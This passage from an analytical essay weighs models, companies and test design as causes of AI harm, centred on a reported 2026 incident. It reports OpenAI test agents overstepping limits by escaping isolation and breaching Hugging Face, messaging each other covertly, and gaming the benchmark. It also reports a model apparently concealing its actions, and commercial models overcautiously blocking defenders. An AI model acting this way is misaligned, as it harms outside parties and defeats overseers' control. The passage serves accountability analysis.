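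Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and its size depends on where the AI's share should have gone. If the deployer should have taken all of it, fault leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone's share should have risen in proportion, fault leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%). Some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. The jurors also answered online, without hearing lawyers or talking to one another. Still, the experiment shows that removing the AI from the list does not guarantee that its blame will pass to the company behind it.

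### Whom managers would hold responsible

Business leaders disagree about who is responsible when AI makes a serious error. *The Adaptive Advantage*, a study published by the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in October 2026, included a survey of more than 1,000 of them. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter would hold the employee who used the AI responsible, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

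About three quarters therefore chose someone inside the company that used the AI, but they disagreed about how far above the employee to look. Each answer has some merit. Entrepreneur describes an American retailer where an employee automated customer emails and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee made the mistake, but a manager could have required a trial run, the risk team could have limited how many emails the system could send, and the vendor could have built in such a limit.

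The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* also reports that 48% of the surveyed managers let AI carry out work only after a person approves it, and 35% use it for suggestions or drafts while a person decides. In both arrangements, a person stands between the AI and the outcome, as the insurer's clerk does, and could become a moral crumple zone. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that senior leaders most often tell him they have never considered who would be responsible.

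Wharton's survey concerned who should get the blame for AI errors, while one by the communications company 8x8 asked more than 2,500 technology executives who actually gets it at their companies. More than half named the chief information officer, CIO Dive reports. That seems to contradict Wharton's result, but the difference in questions may explain why. Technology executives may also notice blame on their own department more than blame on a clerk.

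Experts disagree about whether companies need new ways of managing AI agents to solve this. In 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel, and 69% thought they did, according to *Agentic AI at Scale*. Another 25% disagreed and warned that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people and organisations accountable. An insurer can avoid much of the disagreement by deciding beforehand who may change the quota, who must act on the overturn rate and who can switch the model off.

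### Liability, blame and misalignment

Legal liability depends on the law, moral blame on what a person knew and could have avoided, and misalignment on a stated standard, so each needs a separate judgment. The Tempe crash shows why judging one does not settle the others.

Uber's driving system failed to avoid a pedestrian, so it was misaligned with the standard of safe driving. Its failure to brake in the final moments was not misaligned with Uber's design, because the engineers had deliberately left emergency braking to the driver. Neither judgment makes the software blameworthy or liable. The driver was legally guilty of endangerment and arguably to blame for looking away, but engineers can't learn from her guilt what was wrong with the software. If Uber had replaced only the driver, the next one could have become just as inattentive.

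The prosecutor's decision not to charge Uber does not show that its managers were morally blameless, or that its test programme met a reasonable standard of safety. The NTSB's criticism also does not prove that the company owed anyone damages. Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages arising from the accident.

The insurer could likewise settle its liability without correcting its misalignment. It might pay every claimant who sued and discipline the clerk who confirmed the denials, but if it kept the same model and quota, it would go on denying claims its policy covers.

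## Was the 2026 attack on Hugging Face a failure of the models or of the company?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some commentators concluded that the models were misaligned, and others that OpenAI had been careless. The two groups agree on most of the facts, and much of their dispute comes from where each draws the boundary of the human–AI collective.

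### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks that measure how well an AI agent can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards so that it could see what they were capable of. Each agent was supposed to work independently, in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, which begins two months before the attack:

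| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI's security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents get back onto the internet and exchange messages again |
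| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part. Both were looking for solutions to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that they accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. They also obtained passwords and keys to several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

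### The models' conduct

If the boundary includes only the models, the natural standard is the task OpenAI gave them, including its limits. The strongest evidence is the agents' chain of thought, the text they produced while working through the problem. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover harm to real systems. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the agent that had stopped resumed as if someone with authority had approved.

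Other agents refused to take part, and one called the group's activity "clearly unethical", so an agent could take the test without concluding that it had to attack Hugging Face. By the standard of the assigned task, the agents that did attack were misaligned, whether or not the group was a collective agent. Its members blocked one another's work and argued over tactics, so a single shared goal would predict their behaviour only roughly.

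Before OpenAI released these excerpts, Scott Alexander called the incident a case of misaligned AI in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He concedes that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and that it may have botched the test environment. Some people object that the AI was only doing what it was told, but Alexander replies that misalignment was always going to work like this. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction by converting the whole world into paperclips. He thinks companies create the problem when they train models to succeed at tasks, because the models may then pursue success in ways nobody intended.

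The computer scientist Cal Newport disagrees, arguing that there was no "rogue" agent because getting around restrictions and breaking into servers are exactly what a system built for ExploitGym is designed to do. Alan Woodward, an academic, also told Scientific American that the system had not run amok. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, adds that the models were not cheating from their own perspective, since they had broken no explicit rule.

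These are good objections to the word "rogue", which suggests a rebellion. Alexander himself distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from one that has escaped its developer's servers and is evading human control, and he puts this incident in the milder category. But a model can diverge from its task without malice or rebellion. Newport wrote in July, a month before OpenAI published the agents' reasoning, and his account does not explain why some agents called the attack out of bounds and then joined it.

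The excerpts are imperfect evidence, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced its behaviour. But the agents' actions also fit Alexander's explanation. Most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating. They kept going for days because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

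### The test and its permissions

If the boundary includes the test as well as the models, the standard is that the test should measure hacking ability without letting the agents affect anyone outside it. The test clearly failed to do this, and the more useful question is how much of the failure came from its design.

OpenAI later measured how often its model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran in ChatGPT's scaffold, meaning the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Only the scaffold had changed, so the attack does not show that the model would behave this way wherever people use it. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, similarly calls the incident "kind of an upper bound", though he also expects the usual safeguards to be permeable. However, OpenAI designed the test itself after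 the attack, and even at the lower rate the model would sometimes compromise infrastructure.

The tasks also contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort. It is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely in such cases.

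Reducing the safeguards was at least partly necessary, since OpenAI can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI considered this acceptable because the environment was supposed to be isolated. But OpenAI also had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could have run monitors and still measured what the models could do, so the purpose of the test does little to explain this part of the failure.

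### OpenAI as an organisation

If the boundary includes the whole company, the standard is that OpenAI should act on warnings and stop a dangerous test before it harms outsiders. OpenAI accepts roughly this standard. It has said that the incident should never have happened and that its weak response to early warnings was one of the causes.

The best evidence comes from before July. About six weeks before the attack, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. They let the tests resume after the known faults were fixed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

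OpenAI's training also contributed to the behaviour the company failed to notice. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and test code, and the training reinforced this. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often. OpenAI believes the messages began because it had trained models to cooperate on other tasks, where it allowed them to communicate.

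OpenAI had reason to expect an attack like this. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks already indicated that leading models could carry one out. According to Newport, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had received a warning about a "breakaway hacking incident" while racing to catch up with Anthropic, and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

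Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. This is some defence against the charge that OpenAI should have trained the behaviour away. But a company that can't rely on its models has more reason to monitor them, and by that standard OpenAI failed as an organisation when it left the monitors off.

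Some critics go further. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), summarising a September article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says OpenAI's engineers recognised that a model was exploiting a weakness and "chose not to intervene" because they wanted to see what it could do. Townhall's summary may be harsher than the article.

OpenAI's account supports only part of this. Its staff did reduce the safeguards, and one team saw unauthorised activity in May that the company did not stop. But when the security team investigated in July, it blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. OpenAI does not mention anyone watching the attack on Hugging Face as it happened, and says it discovered the attack a week later. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental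 attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Townhall also reports that 93% of the activity involved tasks no AI model had solved. OpenAI's figure is for the tasks discussed on the message board and refers only to OpenAI's own models.

Failing to notice an attack is a serious fault, but a different one from watching it and letting it continue. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the milder explanation, that it failed to notice. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their findings on how the agents collaborated therefore leave out the earlier warnings and the later takeover of some of OpenAI's own servers, and cannot establish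 what its engineers knew or decided in those periods.

### OpenAI, Hugging Face and the rules on disclosure

The widest of the four boundaries also includes Hugging Face's defences and the rules on reporting incidents. Its standard is that companies and regulators together should limit the damage from an attack and quickly tell the people affected where it came from.

The agents entered through weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processed datasets, then spread through several of its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since closed these weaknesses and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* therefore counts two big lapses, one at each company. Hugging Face's weaknesses helped cause the breach, but their existence did not give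 anyone permission to exploit them.

If the boundary includes Hugging Face, it also includes the defence that worked. Hugging Face had detected the attack, shut the agents out and published a notice three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. In effect, it compensated for part of OpenAI's failure, as the insurer's careful clerk compensates for the model. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators had to switch to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

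Disclosure went less well. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam says that companies report such incidents only voluntarily, and he wants to make reporting mandatory.

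A legal duty to disclose would probably have made little difference in this case, because OpenAI was slow to notice its role but disclosed it a day after making the connection. Such a duty could have mattered in another incident. Common Dreams relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials knew for weeks without telling the public.

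The wider system limited the damage to customers, but Hugging Face had to investigate the attack while the company it came from had not yet noticed it.

### Are "misaligned models" and "human failure" rivals?

The attack can be a failure of both the models and the company. Under the test of causation that Porter and colleagues use, the agents' conduct and OpenAI's carelessness were both causes if the attack would not have happened without either one. Nobody would have attacked Hugging Face if the agents had stopped when a task seemed impossible, however weak the test environment was. The same agents would probably not have got that far if OpenAI had been running its monitors and had acted on the alert. OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

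Finding that the models failed can even strengthen the case against OpenAI, because OpenAI trained them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, worries that it will weaken that case instead. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls the incident a story about OpenAI's "lack of responsibility" and argues that talk of machines with intentions lets the company absolve itself. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility in a similar way when it called its chatbot a separate entity. Her warning is a good reason to name the company alongside the models, but it does not show that the models stayed within their task.

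Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) takes both positions, accepting that people should hold OpenAI accountable while arguing that more people should be extremely concerned about what the agents did.

Newport and Alexander disagree about what to expect next. If Newport is right, companies can avoid such incidents by restricting their tests more carefully. But if Alexander is right, models trained to succeed at tasks will keep looking for ways around those restrictions, and they are becoming more capable.

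The evidence gives both answers some support. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws, and they were back on the internet the same day OpenAI finished its repairs. That counts against relying on containment alone. However, the large effect of the ChatGPT setup and the estimate for the monitors suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. OpenAI is now changing both its training and its security, which makes sense if neither is reliable enough by itself.

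### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies had similar incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half of these cases reached an outside party. The executive's own tally is over 80 incidents, but Mitiga, as a security vendor, has a commercial interest in a high count.

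Anthropic mainly blamed its scaffolds and operations. A misunderstanding with a partner that helped run the tests left the machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The victims included real organisations.

The models here are less at fault than OpenAI's. A model that attacks a real company after its operator told it everything was simulated may be following its instructions exactly. The fault appears once the boundary includes the test. An assessor would still want to know whether the models saw signs that their targets were real, and what they did next.

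Misconfiguration does not always excuse a model's behavior, though. Alexander describes another test at Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos came across the answers on a misconfigured machine. Output from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words suggested that Mythos was working out how to hide what it had done. The faulty setup explains how the model got the answers, but not why it would conceal that.

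Less information is available about Meta and Google. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* counts one incident at Meta and four at Anthropic. A former OpenAI safety worker writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that Anthropic and Meta noticed their incidents only after OpenAI's became public, and have disclosed far fewer details. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its model Gemini in May.

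When a company cites misconfiguration, it at least counts its own test as part of the system being judged. But outsiders can't tell whether the model was also at fault unless the company publishes the model's instructions and a record of what the model did.

### The official definition of a "control incident"

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents like these. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.

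National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their definition of an "SI control incident". It has four parts:

- One or more AI agents act.
- Their actions are significant and uninstructed.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed those measures to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

This puts the agents inside the boundary and takes the standard from the operator, so it is close to a test of direct alignment. The attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Rogoff points out that the models had broken no explicit rule, but the word "implicit" covers this, since an operator need not list every company that an agent must not attack. The phrase "one or more" also allows the agents to be judged as a group. This matters for the agent that resumed its attack after another posted "GO", because it might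 seem to have been following an instruction if judged alone, even though OpenAI had not instructed the group to attack anyone.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a command that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. If the insurer's managers tell their model to deny valid claims and it complies, that is even more clearly not a control incident, regardless of how many patients go unpaid.

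Anthropic's case is harder to classify. The agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as one example of a control incident, so the case could still be a control incident even if the test was misconfigured. But if the models attacked only what their instructions described as simulated targets, it is doubtful that their actions were uninstructed.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. The July attack was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This category gives companies a reason to record early warnings. What OpenAI's team saw in May would have been at least a near-miss.

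The definition concerns what agents do, but most of the guidance concerns what companies should do. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists advice on limiting agents' access, preparing to shut them down, and checking that monitors and other controls work before restarting them. OpenAI fell short of that advice in July, when it restarted its tests without running its reasoning monitors on them. The guidance came out three months later, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke a rule it knew about, but assessors can use it as a standard for the next incident.

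The executive writing in TechRadar objects that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and that none of the outside victims was doing either when the agents reached them. The executive also criticises the exclusion of agents that obey an attacker's hidden commands. That exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to count how often agents depart from their instructions on their own, but a victim needs protection whether or not an attacker is directing the agent.

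Other documents may cover some of this. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. For now, the agencies ask companies to voluntarily share details of control incidents with the government and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as they can. Existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents still apply.

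## Who should set the boundary, and how should it be reported?

The American agencies that defined a "control incident" decided that an AI agent which follows its operator's instructions cannot cause one. They had the authority to decide that for their own guidance, but someone assessing the insurer has no such authority. Either the managers or the claimants will probably object to whatever boundary the assessor picks, so the assessor needs to choose it by a method both sides can inspect.

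*Boundary critique* is a method for doing this. The social scientist Werner Ulrich developed it in the 1980s from the work of C. West Churchman, an American systems theorist who wanted planners to "sweep in" more of the world until they could see the whole problem. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, explain that Ulrich's experience as a policy analyst turned him against this aim. Sweeping in never ends, and it implies that the best thinker is whoever takes on the biggest problem. An assessor who added hospitals to the insurer's case would soon want to add the firms that supply the hospitals' software, and might never reach a verdict. Ulrich accepts that every boundary leaves something out, and he judges analysts by how openly they deal with what they omit.

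### Why facts, values and boundaries depend on one another

In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, Ulrich pictures facts, values and boundary judgments as the corners of a triangle. Changing one is likely to change the others.

Suppose that 200 of the 360 people whom the insurer's clerks wrongly deny go on to appeal, and the appeals office restores 180 of their claims. Managers who look only at contested denials see an office that corrects nine errors in ten, and they may sincerely believe that the company treats its customers fairly. If they widen the boundary to include people who never appeal, they also have to consider the 160 people who had valid claims, got nothing and did not complain. "Handle complaints fairly" then looks like a worse standard than "pay everyone we owe". The managers could also start by adopting the stricter standard, which would require them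 to look beyond the appeals office's records to find those 160 people.

Ulrich calls this "systemic triangulation", which means examining each corner in light of the other two. It helps explain why some disagreements are never resolved. A manager who says the process works and a charity worker who says it does not may both have their facts right but be talking about different systems. Ulrich considers every such claim partial in two senses, because it covers only some of what could matter and serves some people better than others.

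### Twelve questions for the insurer

To find out what a claim leaves out, Ulrich proposes twelve questions in four groups. This is a shortened version of the list that Ulrich gives in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*:

| Group | Who? | What? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the system serve? | What is its purpose? | How do people measure improvement? |
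| Power | Who can change that measure? | What does the decision-maker control? | What is beyond the decision-maker's control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What do people rely on to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | What frees those people from the assumptions of those involved? | Which views of improvement count, and how do people reconcile them? |

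People answer each question twice, once for what is and once for what ought to be. The two answers often differ, which points to an unsettled boundary. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that groups begin with what ought to be. Most people find it easier to describe their hopes than the assumptions behind the present situation. This order also brings the group's values into the open before it starts describing facts.

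In the motivation group, the insurer could ask how it measures improvement. It now counts the files each clerk closes in a day, but claimants would say it should count the valid claims it pays on time. A manager who had to write both answers on one page would find the current measure hard to defend.

The power group includes a question about what the decision-maker does not control. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that the people who run a system should not control everything that affects it, so that they remain accountable. The insurer's managers set the quota, write the model's instructions, choose which files to audit and decide how many people work in the appeals office. Arguably, they should not control the audit or the staffing of appeals.

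One question about knowledge is what guarantees success. The insurer would point to the clerk who confirms each denial. Ulrich and Reynolds warn against "false guarantors", such as experts whose knowledge is incomplete or who allow for no uncertainty. Clerks who overturn only one in ten wrong recommendations are also a false guarantor. An outside reviewer who checked a sample of finished files, including uncontested denials, would be a better guarantor.

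From the legitimacy group of questions, the insurer could ask who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. Nobody speaks for the 160 people who never appealed. A patients' charity could do so if the insurer let it see their files with the names removed.

The questions can be hard to use. A reader who had studied them for a master's degree commented on Ulrich's article that her interviewees appreciated the essence of the questions, but that she found the wording inaccessible to those who most need to question experts. Ulrich replied that the short version is enough for most people once they understand what each question is for. He also hopes that everyone will learn boundary critique at school, but that would not help claimants who have already been denied. An assessor who interviews claimants would do better to ask, "Was there anything about your case that nobody wanted to hear?"

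### People between two boundaries

Gerald Midgley, a British systems researcher, examined who gets left out when people draw a boundary. *Stretching the Concept of Boundary* describes how he built on the work of Churchman and Ulrich. Midgley sees a boundary as the limit of the knowledge people treat as relevant, which they have to draw before they can learn anything about a situation.

Midgley is especially interested in conflicts where one group draws a narrow boundary and another a wider one. Each group has values that go with its boundary. Some people and issues fall inside the wider boundary but outside the narrower one. In his account, these tend to acquire a status that helps one side prevail, and institutions can make that status permanent. The narrow boundary wins if people come to regard them as "profane", or not worth attention, and the wide one wins if people regard them as "sacred".

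The 160 claimants who did not appeal are in this position. The managers' boundary includes only contested denials, while the charity's includes everyone with a valid claim. Managers may say that people with a good case would have appealed, which makes the silent claimants easy to ignore. If the annual report gives only the success rate of appeals, the company leaves these claimants out every year without anyone having to defend the decision. A newspaper story about one patient who could not pay for an operation might make them hard to ignore within a week, though the facts about the other 159 would not have changed.

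An assessor's choice of method can leave such people out again. *The theory and practice of boundary critique* describes a project that helped several agencies develop housing services for older people. It concludes that boundary critique influences a project mainly through the design of its methods, which can protect the contributions of marginal groups. In *The Systemic Intervention Approach*, Midgley (2023) has researchers examine the boundary first and then combine methods to suit it. At the insurer, a questionnaire enclosed with appeal decisions would miss all 160 people. A researcher could instead phone a random sample of everyone the company has denied, with an interpreter available.

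### Can a boundary be wrong?

Ulrich holds that no method can identify the right boundary. Boundary critique shows the alternatives, but choosing among them is a matter of "legitimacy rather than of validity", and Ulrich leaves that choice to democratic institutions.

This is convincing when the choice depends on whose interests count. The managers and the claimants can agree that an appeal takes eight months and still disagree about whether the delay should count against the company. Measuring the delay more exactly would not settle that disagreement, so someone with the authority to decide has to do so after hearing both sides.

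But some boundaries are wrong for the question being asked. Suppose the insurer's board consults a patients' panel, votes to leave the quota out of the assessment, and announces that its clerks and model together wrongly deny 1% of valid claims. Even if the vote was proper, the announcement is false, because clerks working under the quota leave 3.6% of valid claims wrongly denied.

Ulrich might reply that the board has made a boundary judgment here too. He counts even a mistaken forecast as one, because people who overlook a consequence have in effect excluded it. Used this broadly, the term no longer distinguishes a board that chose to ignore the quota from one that added up its figures wrongly. However, Ulrich and Reynolds also accept that people may need careful inquiry, sometimes with professional help, to work out what a boundary implies. This suggests that people with a legitimate say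 should choose the question and decide whose interests count, and that the evidence should then determine which parts an assessor must include to answer it.

A legitimate process can also neglect a small group. If all the insurer's customers voted on the boundary, thousands who had never made a claim might prefer a cheap audit that ignored uncontested denials. Ulrich's questions would expose this but could not prevent it. In another exchange below his article, Ulrich said he concentrates on argument but conceded that other kinds of pressure are needed too. He agreed that irresponsible organisations tend to respond only to arguments about cost. The 160 claimants may therefore need a regulator as well as a good argument.

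Somebody also has to choose the people who set the boundary. Ulrich acknowledges that deciding which stakeholders to consult is itself a boundary judgment that needs criticism. If the managers appoint the patients' panel, the panel may end up choosing the managers' boundary. If a committee appoints the panel instead, somebody still has to choose the committee.

This regress has no logical end, but an assessor can start somewhere and make mistakes easy to correct. When Martin Reynolds evaluated three rural planning projects in Botswana, he first wrote down his own view of what such planning should achieve and for whom, then described what the projects did. He listed the intended beneficiaries as the rural poor, future generations and non-human nature. He chose the list alone, but readers can name anyone they think he left out. Public institutions can also stop the regress. Midgley and Pinzón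 argue that participative governance can establish fair ways of making decisions when people do not reach a consensus. The insurer's regulator already has legal authority to decide what the company must report.

It doesn't matter who chooses the boundary if every plausible choice gives the same verdict. Under the four boundaries that gave conflicting verdicts at a limit of 2%, the wrongful denial rates were 4.0%, 1.0%, 3.6% and 1.8%. The insurer would pass under all four if the limit were 5% and fail under all four if it were 0.5%. The choice of boundary affects the verdict only if the limit is at least 1% but below 4%. An assessor who checks this first may not need to settle who should choose.

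### Which parts to include

After people have agreed on the question, an assessor can apply several criteria to each part of the insurer. Would changing it change the outcome? Can the insurer control it? Can the assessor observe it? Can anyone hold it to account? The answers often disagree:

| Part | Changes denials? | Insurer controls it? | Assessor can observe it? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
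| Model | Yes | Partly | Yes, by testing | No |
| Clerk | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Quota | Yes | Yes | If managers disclose it | Only through the managers |
| Developer's hidden fraud setting | Yes | No | Not directly | Only through the developer |
| Director who signs the annual report | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the developer has secretly tuned the model to suspect fraud, and this setting accounts for 200 of its 400 wrong recommendations. Without it, the same clerks and appeals office would leave 90 people unpaid instead of 180, so the setting doubles the harm. But the insurer cannot change it, the assessor cannot see it, and no one can fine it. An assessor who required all four conditions would leave the setting out, and would probably conclude that the insurer had a poor model or careless clerks.

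The best criterion for including a part is whether changing it would affect the outcome. Observability, control and accountability are better treated as information about the parts. If an assessor left out whatever is hard to observe, companies could shrink the boundary by keeping secrets. A boundary based on control would depend on whom the assessment is for. STPA analysts usually stop at what their clients can influence, but a regulator can influence both the developer and the insurer. If accountability were the test, the assessor would have to leave out the model itself.

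Used alone, this criterion would include far too much, since even school lessons in letter-writing have some effect on denials. It needs a threshold that suits the decision. With 180 people unpaid and a limit of 200, the insurer passes by 20 claims. An assessor could therefore include any part where a realistic change would add more than 20 wrongful denials or remove a similar number. The fraud setting easily qualifies, but school lessons do not unless someone can show that a plausible change in them would have an effect that large within the assessment period.

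### Do wide boundaries dilute responsibility?

Including so many parts could make everyone a little responsible and leave nobody to answer for the harm. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less when the story included a careless developer. The insurer's managers might welcome a report that spread the fault over a developer, 50 clerks and a dozen hospitals.

But including the developer does not make a manager who ignored the overturn rate any less responsible. Responsibility is obscured when an assessor writes only that "the system failed". The assessor can avoid this by recording, for each part, who could have changed it, what that person knew, and what they did. A narrow report can also obscure responsibility, since one that covers only the model and the clerk leaves out the manager.

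### Can anyone test a wide boundary?

Another worry is that testing the whole collective is impractical. Developers can run a test on a model thousands of times and compare the results with those of a rival, whereas every insurer has its own clerks, screens and rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only tests of models and their responses are practical on a large scale. They agree that comparisons between companies are important, but think researchers often put comparability ahead of validity. They propose holding the scaffold fixed so that testers can compare models under the same conditions.

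This would help with the hidden fraud setting. The assessor could put a second developer's model into the insurer's scaffold and give both models the same files. If the first model recommended denying 400 valid claims and the second only 200, the assessor would know that something about the first model caused the extra errors. The assessor still wouldn't know what it was, but the insurer would have a reason to ask the developer.

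Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that clicks, response times and completed tasks show whether a system achieves the goals of the company that deploys it, which may differ from what its users need. This is their answer to the claim that companies already test their whole systems by tracking such figures. The insurer's daily count of closed files has the same weakness, since it rises even when a clerk confirms every wrong denial.

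The insurer can test the whole process by asking experts to decide finished claims again. Suppose they re-examine a random sample of 2,000 of the year's 10,000 valid claims. If they find that 3.6% of the sample was wrongly denied, the true figure is probably between 2.9% and 4.3%, so the insurer has clearly exceeded its 2% limit. If they find 1.8%, the range is about 1.3% to 2.3%, and the assessor cannot tell whether the insurer has met the limit. These are 95% confidence intervals, and they assume that the experts make no mistakes. A wide boundary is therefore testable, but confirming a narrow pass may require checking nearly every file. An assessor who cannot check that many should report the result as uncertain instead of switching to a boundary that is easier to test.

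### Boundaries in European law

Legislators and engineers have already drawn boundaries. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. This is close to the distinction between a model and a model with its scaffold.

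The Act also separates a *provider* from a *deployer*. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. One company can be both. If the insurer licenses a language model and builds the instructions, search tool and screen around it, the insurer may be both provider and deployer of the resulting system, while the developer is the provider of the model.

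The clerks are not part of the "AI system" as the Act defines it, but the Act covers their work through the deployer's duties. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that allowing three minutes per file does not give the clerks the necessary support. The quota would then matter legally even though it lies outside the system.

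These duties depend on whether the system is high-risk, which the Act defines largely by purpose. Annex III includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not expressly mention deciding claims, so the insurer's pricing model could be high-risk while its claims model is not. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the managers began using the claims model to set premiums, the insurer could take on those duties without altering the software.

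The Act's boundaries are meant to allocate duties, so an assessor can use them to find out who is responsible for what. They are less useful for deciding whether the insurer is misaligned, because the 180 claimants are still unpaid whether or not the claims model is listed in an annex.

### A boundary that moves with the system under test

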